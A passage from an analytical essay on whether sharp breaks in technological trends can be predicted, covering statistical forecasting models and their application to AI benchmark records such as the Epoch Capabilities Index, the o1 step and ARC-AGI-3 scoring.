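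The existing count doesn't show whether the trends were uneven before their first break. A fairer test would classify each trend using only the records from before that break. Unevenness might still help predict breaks, because in McNerney and colleagues' model, a design with one or two bad bottlenecks improves in irregular bursts.

### Trends that break more than once

Of the 20 trends with a break, 14 (70%) had more than one, which suggests that one break is a warning of another. Among trends with a robust break, however, the share with more than one falls to 25%. To show how much of this could be chance, the last two columns of the table give the average result of scattering the same number of breaks at random over the 38 trends.

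| Kind of break | Breaks found | Trends with at least one | Of those, share with more | Trends with at least one, by chance | Of those, share with more, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88 | 20 | 70% | 34 | 75% |
| Large | 39 | 15 | 67% | 25 | 42% |
| Robust | 20 | 16 | 25% | 16 | 23% |
| Large and robust | 14 | 12 | 17% | 12 | 16% |

Robust breaks are spread across the trends almost exactly as they would be by chance, so a trend that has clearly broken once doesn't seem especially likely to break again.

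Breaks are much more concentrated in particular trends when we include the less certain ones. If these breaks were spread at random, about 34 trends would have at least one, but only 20 do. This may only be because some trends are noisy or fit the standard curves badly, which makes many of their data points look like jumps.

The comparison is rough because some trends cover thousands of years and others only a few decades. AI Impacts puts the repeat rates slightly higher, at 78% for all breaks and 29% for robust ones, when it leaves out trends it had not searched thoroughly enough to find a second break.

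### Changes in the growth rate

Of the 38 trends Grace examined, 15 had at least one fairly sharp change in their rate of progress. In 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Twenty trends had a discontinuity in total, so at most six of the other 23 did. The association is strong, but Grace calls it a quick observation that needs checking.

Much of it could come from the way the formula works, because a change of pace can look like one or more jumps. Suppose a metric rises steadily by 1 unit a year for 50 years, then steadily by 20 units a year. The first yearly reading at the new rate shows 20 years' worth of progress at the old rate, which counts as a 19-year discontinuity. If the researcher keeps using the average rate since the start, the next two readings count as discontinuities of about 14 and 11 years. If readings come only every five years, the first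 one at the new rate is 95 years ahead of trend.

Some jumps were too large to be explained by one year of growth at a new, faster rate. In 1987 the superconducting temperature record moved 140 years ahead of trend, but a year at the cuprates' faster rate would account for a lead of only about 13 years. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2 put the airspeed record 19 years ahead of trend. AI Impacts finds that growth in that record rose that year from 16 to 129 miles an hour per year, and one year at the new rate would account for a lead of only seven years.

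The number of breaks in a trend can depend on how the researcher fits it. The land speed record climbed much faster once jet cars arrived, yet it has no break if the researcher fits a single straight line to it. Fitting several separate lines to the same records gives four breaks, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years.

Even where both the jump and the change of pace are real, they happen at the same time, so someone watching the growth rate would usually notice the change only after the jump.

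### Earlier advances and divided experts

Korzekwa looked for signs in the history around major advances rather than in the shape of a curve. He noticed that big, famous advances often follow smaller, lesser-known ones, and that these smaller advances often end a long period of stagnation. The laser and penicillin fit this pattern, as do the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first transatlantic flight. The cable and the flight came during about a century of rapid progress in steamships, when crossing times fell by a factor of four.

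Another of Korzekwa's examples is the Haber process, which turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia for fertiliser. Two other ways of capturing nitrogen came before it, and the second was more than twice as good as the first. He dates the Haber process too late, to 1920. A German factory was using it by 1913, but that was still after the other two methods.

Even nuclear weapons followed at least one notable advance in chemical explosives. But the energy in a kilogram of explosive had risen by only 20% in the previous hundred years, so no one could have predicted from that record that nuclear weapons would increase it more than a thousandfold.

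Korzekwa suggests several reasons for the pattern. A war can increase spending on both old and new kinds of weapon. An old method can also run into difficulties, which pushes people to try others. For example, nobody would have needed argon flashes if arc lamps could be made bright enough. He also thinks the general acceleration of technology between 1700 and 2000 may be enough to explain the pattern, because almost any advance in that period followed unusually fast progress. If so, the warning sign was present for centuries, including in fields that had no sudden jump.

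Fast earlier progress also tends to make a break smaller. Korzekwa was often surprised to find that progress just before a famous invention had shrunk or eliminated the discontinuity he expected to measure. Rapid progress may help predict an important invention, but it is evidence against a sharp break in the metric.

He also found that experts usually disagreed about what would work until somebody succeeded. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work. Experts had similar disputes over the Atlantic cable, the atomic bomb and penicillin. The first transatlantic flight is an exception, since the competing teams don't seem to have disagreed about anything major.

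These experts generally understood the problem and knew which questions remained open. Medical researchers, for instance, argued about whether penicillin was stable and effective, but not about whether the fungus produced something that killed bacteria. This kind of disagreement might distinguish a field close to success from one that is confused. But Korzekwa started from successes, so his examples can't show how often experts disagree in this way and no success follows, which is probably very common.

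His other two patterns are that first versions are poor and that progress speeds up after them. He estimates a roughly 50% chance that at least one of the four patterns is mostly wrong, which would mean about 84% confidence in each if they were equally reliable and independent. He also drew most of his cases from a search for discontinuities.

### The step-and-wait model

A statistical model can be tested on years that it hasn't seen. Sood and colleagues, who studied how rival technologies affect the size of steps, built theirs on the assumption that a technology's performance stays flat until it jumps. One part of the model predicts the wait until the next step and the other predicts its size:

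expected wait = K × this technology's typical wait × effect of current conditions

expected step = M × this technology's typical step × effect of current conditions

K and M are the same for every technology, and the conditions include the number of rivals. For a new technology, the model starts from the average of the others, then gives more weight to the technology's own history as its steps accumulate. Actual waits and steps vary around the expected values. Sood and colleagues show in an online appendix that fitting the two parts separately gives the same answer as fitting them together.

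The data cover 804 years of performance across the 25 technologies, and the typical pace of improvement varies greatly. Incandescent lamps improved by about 12% every 20 years, while magnetic memory improved by about 42% every 15 months.

The model is little help in predicting when the next step will come. Neither the size of the last step nor the time between the last two steps significantly predicted the time until the next one, so a long pause doesn't mean that a step is due. The next step came sooner in technologies with many earlier steps. This helps identify technologies that improve often, but not the year of their next step.

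To test the model, the researchers held back each technology's last five years of data and tried to predict them. They tested several rival models the same way. The table shows the median errors, converted from logarithms to percentages.

| Forecast | Error without the conditions | Error with the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Step-and-wait | 22% | 14% |
| No change for five years | 27% | – |
| S-shaped (logistic) curve | 31% | 36% |
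| Exponential curve | 57% | 35% |

The step-and-wait model did best, but without the extra conditions it was only slightly better than a no-change forecast. On a second measure, which divides each error by the technology's level of performance, the full model had an error of 7% and the no-change forecast had an error of 6%.

The model's results for individual technologies suggest why. It had almost no error for arc lamps, optical discs and ordinary batteries, most likely because their performance stayed flat, as the model predicted. Its forecasts were off by a factor of about four for LED lamps and about five for magneto-optical discs. The model seems to predict flat performance over a few years well, but large improvements much less well.

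### The random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, make no attempt to predict individual steps. They estimate how wrong a simple forecast is likely to be. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + average yearly change + random shock

A shock has a lasting effect. If a cost suddenly halves, the model expects it to continue falling from the new level, not to return to the old trend line. Forecasts therefore become less accurate the further ahead they look. With m years of past changes, the expected squared error after t years is

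(m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) × (t + t² ÷ m)

in units of the squared size of a typical yearly shock. The t comes from shocks that build up over time, and t² ÷ m from error in estimating the average change. With five years of past changes, a ten-year forecast will typically be wrong by about 7.7 yearly shocks. With 16 years, the error falls to about 4.3.

Farmer and Lafond collected cost data on 66 technologies, mostly chemicals, electronics and energy, and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. From each point in the past, they forecast later costs using only the data up to then. This produced 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for 20 years ahead or less. The errors grew with time much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it implies.

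The model matched them once the researchers let 63% of each year's shock carry over into the next year, which makes the changes in consecutive years correlate at about 0.45. An unusually large fall in cost would then be a sign of a larger-than-average fall the next year, but not in later years. Even this weak signal may be partly an effect of averaging. When the researchers estimated the carry-over for each technology separately, the average implied a correlation of only about 0.25. Many of their figures are yearly averages, and yearly averages of a pure random walk would show about the same correlation.

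For sharp breaks, the most useful result is the size of ordinary shocks. Farmer and Lafond find that these are larger in technologies that improve faster:

typical shock = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly rate of improvement

When a technology improves by 10% a year, a typical shock equals about one year of progress, so a break worth ten years of progress would require a shock more than ten times the typical size. If shocks follow a bell curve, this would practically never happen. At 1% a year, a typical shock equals nearly three years of progress, so a ten-year break would require a shock only 3.6 times the typical size, though that would still happen only about once in 7,000 years.

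Under the model, a large break is therefore nearly impossible. The forecast errors gave little evidence that extreme shocks are more common than the model implies, and the researchers conclude that abrupt changes of trend happen but are too small and rare to spoil most forecasts. Their sample may make progress look more predictable than it is, because they dropped 13 technologies on the basis of data that a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had. It also consists mainly of the costs of mass-produced goods, which are less likely to jump suddenly than a record that a single ship or rocket can break.

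Adding information about production doesn't seem to improve forecasts much. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on this law with forecasts based only on time. In most cases, both were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts.

### Hits and false alarms

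Breaks are rare, so even a good warning sign would produce many false alarms. AI Impacts found that 1.4% of new data points were large robust breaks, and 4.9% were in the 12 trends that had at least one. A forecaster who knew in advance which trends those were and predicted a break at every new data point would still have been wrong about 19 times out of 20.

Uneven trends were about twice as likely as consistent ones to have a discontinuity of any kind. Even if the same were true of large robust breaks, and the unevenness always appeared before the break, the yearly chance of such a break would rise only from about 0.1% to 0.2%. A warning, based on unevenness, that a large robust break would happen within ten years would be wrong about 98% of the time. Such warnings would also miss many breaks, since about half of the trends with a discontinuity had a consistent shape.

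None of these signs gives a usable warning of when a trend will break. Tracking a rival technology separately, as someone could have done with rockets before 1957, is more promising.

A break may be more useful as a sign of what comes next. Grace suggests expecting faster progress after one. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern well. According to Korzekwa, by 1960 some released about 1,000 times as much energy per kilogram as the first ones. A jump like the Great Eastern's, which came mostly from one builder's ambition, gives much less reason to expect faster progress than a jump that introduces a method others can improve.

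## AI benchmarks as a later test

Measurements of AI systems since 2021 came after both AI Impacts' study and the argument about contested metrics, so they can serve as new test cases. Most come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers give to many AI models.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark makes a poor long-term metric, because early models all score near zero and later ones all score near 100%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gets round this by combining more than 50 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links a model's capability to its score on a benchmark:

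expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability around that point. ARC-AGI and WeirdML are equally difficult, but to go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. This lets it compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, reports that the fit uses no information about time or computing power, so it doesn't force progress to look smooth over time. But a sudden gain on one benchmark barely moves an index built from dozens, just as improving one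 part barely changes the cost of a machine with many parts.

The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In theory, a gain of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, though Epoch warns that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling in the length of tasks that AI systems could complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

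The index is a good example of a contested metric, since several of the best-funded companies in the world are competing to build the most capable model. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for almost a year after its release in March 2023. The lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, by Epoch's count, and the median leader held the lead for about seven weeks.

That count somewhat overstates the rivalry. Epoch treats any increase as a change of lead, even one well within the margin of error, and OpenAI's models often overtook its own earlier ones. A later edition of the index lists 13 successive leading models from September 2024 to June 2026: ten from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic.

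### The o1 step

The two largest steps in the index up to June 2026 came from OpenAI's o1 models. In September 2024 o1-mini raised the record of 130.0 by about 6.6 points, and in December o1 added about 6.1 more. None of the four earlier changes of lead had added more than about 1.2 points.

Before o1-mini, the record had risen by 4.2 points in 1.27 years, or 3.3 points a year. About 0.23 years had passed since the last record, so AI Impacts' formula gives

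discontinuity = 6.6 ÷ 3.3 − 0.23 ≈ 1.8 years

The December step was larger than any before September but only about 0.6 years ahead of trend, because o1-mini had already made the trend steeper. Measured as a single event against the earlier rate, the two releases come to about 3.4 years.

These sizes are very uncertain, mainly because few benchmarks cover the early models. Epoch's later edition gives GPT-4 a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1. If GPT-4's true score was at the bottom of that interval, the earlier trend was about 7.3 points a year and o1-mini was only about eight months ahead of it. If it was at the top, there had been no progress since GPT-4, and the formula can't give a size because it divides by the trend's yearly gain.

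The o1 models were the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI trained them to do this with reinforcement learning. In a simple version of the method, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to reason in the ways that led to correct answers. Earlier language models had learned mainly by predicting human text, with some later training on which answers people preferred.

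Epoch reports that the record score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason in this way. The gains may be narrower than they look from the index, since Epoch notes that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to check. We would expect this if training depends on checking answers.

Reasoning models may not explain all of the faster growth. Another Epoch analysis dates the change of pace to April 2024, five months before o1-mini, though a date estimated from so few records could easily be wrong by months. Non-reasoning models also began improving faster. Their best score rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 137.6 in February 2025, or about 11 points a year. By then they had overtaken o1-mini, so reasoning models had reached that level about five months before non-reasoning models did.

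This tests a looser version of the new-mechanism hypothesis, because a training method isn't a new physical principle. The result resembles the cases of jet cars and lasers more than that of nuclear weapons. The new method beat the old record by a modest amount at first, and most of its effect came from the faster growth that followed.

The evidence on contested metrics is mixed. The index stayed smooth by AI Impacts' standard, but intense competition didn't prevent a step more than five times as large as any recent one. OpenAI made that step by changing the training method, as the ImageNet contest and AlphaFold 2 might have led people to expect. This better fits the idea that competition speeds up progress than the idea that it eliminates large improvements.

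Christiano's prediction that AI would become less jumpy as the field grew has held up fairly well since then. Between o1 and June 2026, the largest step was about 3.2 points, roughly half the size of either o1 step. The leaders also seem to have stayed close. In November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable on the index. But this comparison of step sizes depends on two large steps that one company made three months apart.

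### ARC-AGI-3 and the trouble with percentages

The ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. The score depends partly on how few actions a system takes compared with human players.

Hardly anyone had trained a system for ARC-AGI-3's games before its launch, so it is close to a metric that nobody had targeted. Every leading model scored below 1% at first (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The table shows how the record rose under ARC Prize's standard test setup.

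| Date | Model | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | −5.3 |
| Late May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | −4.2 |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | −2.5 |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | −0.8 |
| Early September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 |

In percentages, the record barely changed for three months and then rose sharply. A score that can't go below 0% or above 100% will usually follow this pattern even if the underlying ability improves steadily. It rises slowly while nearly every task is too hard, quickly when many tasks are within reach, and slowly again when few are left to solve.

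Log-odds remove most of this distortion. They are the natural logarithm of the score divided by what remains:

log-odds = ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

For a score of 30.16%, this is ln(0.3016 ÷ 0.6984) ≈ −0.8. Rearranging Epoch's formula shows why the conversion helps:

log-odds = slope × (capability − difficulty)

If capability rises steadily, so do the log-odds of a benchmark score. From March to 24 July, the log-odds of the record ARC-AGI-3 score rose by about 4.5 units in four months, or 1.1 a month. They rose by about 1.4 units over the next six weeks, to early September, or 1.0 a month. By AI Impacts' formula, GPT-6 Astra was about three months ahead of a straight line through the percentages but almost exactly on trend in log-odds.

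Three points can't show that a trend is steady, and the other two make it look less steady. The record gained about 0.5 units a month from March to late May, then 1.6 units in the 15 days between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The starting point is also uncertain, because Opus 4.6's score of half a percent is equivalent to about a quarter of one game out of the 55 that ARC Prize uses. If Opus 4.6 had scored twice as much by luck, its log-odds would have been 0.7 higher. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* also shows that ARC Prize reworded its test prompt around the time of the Opus 4.8 result, to invite models to carry notes forward, and didn't retest the earlier models.

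General capability can't explain the July jump, because Epoch rates GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1) and Opus 5 (161.6) almost equally. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, ARC Prize credited Opus 5 with stronger logical reasoning, which let it explore and plan with less help, but OpenAI had a different explanation.

### How the test setup changes the record

A model plays a game through software that shows it each frame and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's standard software lets the model keep written notes between moves but discards its hidden reasoning. OpenAI reported that changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, and claimed that Sol would then beat Opus 5. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but not software made for the benchmark. If OpenAI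 is right, much of the July jump came from the way ARC Prize had tested Sol.

The same problem is larger for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize also tested it with software that preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the same model:

| Reasoning effort | Standard software | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
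| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, the change of software added 3.7 units of log-odds, more than the standard series gains in three months. It also lowered the cost from about $26,000 to $17,000. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news reports for comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two figures come from different tests.

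ARC Prize's *Results* lists even higher scores for four later models, from October and November 2026. They range from 97% to 100%, with GPT-6.2 at 100%. But the GPT-6 score in *Results* matches the run with OpenAI's adapter, and the list doesn't give the software used for each model, so these scores can't extend the standard series, which ends at 62.7%.

The results partly support the idea that neglected metrics have easy gains. Features that OpenAI had already built raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6% without a better model. However, ARC Prize deliberately chooses tasks that people find easy and current AI systems find hard. Scores on a new ARC benchmark therefore start near zero, and any general improvement in AI can raise them quickly, even if nobody targets the benchmark.

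### Whether the scoring rule creates the jump

Researchers have argued about a related problem since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" of language models. On some tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, small models did no better than chance, but models above a certain size did much better. These jumps in performance occur as models get larger rather than from one year to the next, but the same scoring rules affect both kinds of jump.

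In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University argued that the scoring rule produces most of these jumps. Suppose a test gives credit only if all ten digits of an answer are right. If the digits are independent, the score is the chance of getting one digit right, raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Score for the whole answer | Log-odds of the score |
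|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | −6.9 |
| 70% | 2.8% | −3.5 |
| 90% | 35% | −0.6 |

Accuracy on each digit rises evenly, while the score stays near zero and then jumps. Converting the score to log-odds makes its rise look nearly even, but this works only if the test is large enough to detect a score of 0.1%. On a 50-question test, a model at that level would almost certainly score zero.

Schaeffer and his colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact answer, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct string of digits, the sudden jumps in performance disappeared. They also made vision models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough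 scoring rule.

One reply is that giving credit only for exact answers is sometimes the right test. A sum with one wrong digit is useless to an accountant, so a jump in exact answers can be a real jump in usefulness even if the underlying skill improved gradually. The scoring rule then acts as a threshold, like the width of the Atlantic, which kept aircraft from setting the record for crossing speed until steady improvement let them fly that far.

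Later experiments suggest that scoring rules don't explain every sudden jump in benchmark scores. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text, rather than by size. On some tasks, models performed at chance until they predicted text well enough, then improved, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random starting points. On some tasks, the copies split into a group that learned the skill and a group that didn't, and the chance of success rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one copy at each size could therefore see a sudden jump.

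The dispute has narrowed but not ended. Schaeffer's explanation probably accounts for many of the original examples, but not all. For ARC-AGI-3, both the scoring and the software affect the results. ARC Prize finds that once a leading model understands a game, it usually needs about as few actions as a person. Understanding may therefore come abruptly in each game, even though the average over 55 games is smoother.

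### ARC-AGI-2 as a comparison

ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series, uses puzzles rather than games, and it attracted heavy competition almost immediately. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries to a public contest from March to November 2025, and that the best entry scored 24%. At least two people without training had solved each puzzle.

Commercial models soon did far better. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, reports a score of 84.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026. ARC Prize lists 92.5% for GPT-5.6 in July, 95.0% for GPT-6 in September and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November.

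The best score rose by about 2.9 units of log-odds in the three months between the contest and February, close to the pace of ARC-AGI-3. This exaggerates the change, because contest entries had to run on limited hardware without internet access. From February to November, the best score rose by only about 1.4 units, or 0.16 a month.

ARC-AGI-2 scores rose at about a seventh of ARC-AGI-3's pace, but competition is probably not the reason. ARC-AGI-2 scores were already near their ceiling in February, and the last few puzzles on any benchmark may be unusually hard or badly designed. When ARC-AGI-2 scores had more room to improve, they rose quickly despite many competitors. The two benchmarks therefore give little support to the idea that a contested metric jumps less than a neglected one.

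### Why ten years is out of reach

If a metric has risen steadily for T years, a ten-year break requires a single gain of roughly 10 ÷ T times all the progress so far. A metric with a century of history would need a gain equal to a tenth of its past progress. When o1-mini appeared, the trend since GPT-4 covered 1.27 years, so a ten-year break would have required about eight times the progress made in that period. The record would have had to jump from 130 to about 164, higher than any model had reached by June 2026.

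The standard is now even harder to meet. At 14 points a year, a ten-year break requires a jump of about 140 points. In Epoch's later edition, only 108 points separate StableLM, a weak model from April 2023 that scores 54, from Claude Fable 5, which scores 162.

A ten-year break is impossible on ARC-AGI-3. The log-odds of the record score rose by about 13 units a year between March and July 2026, so a ten-year break would require a gain of more than 130 units, but going from 0.1% to 99.9% is a gain of only 13.8.

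As with other fast-moving metrics, the absence of a ten-year break in AI benchmarks is not evidence for or against any of the proposed conditions. The size of a step relative to the usual step in the same metric is more informative, as is the time the older method takes to catch up. By those standards, o1-mini was a clear jump.
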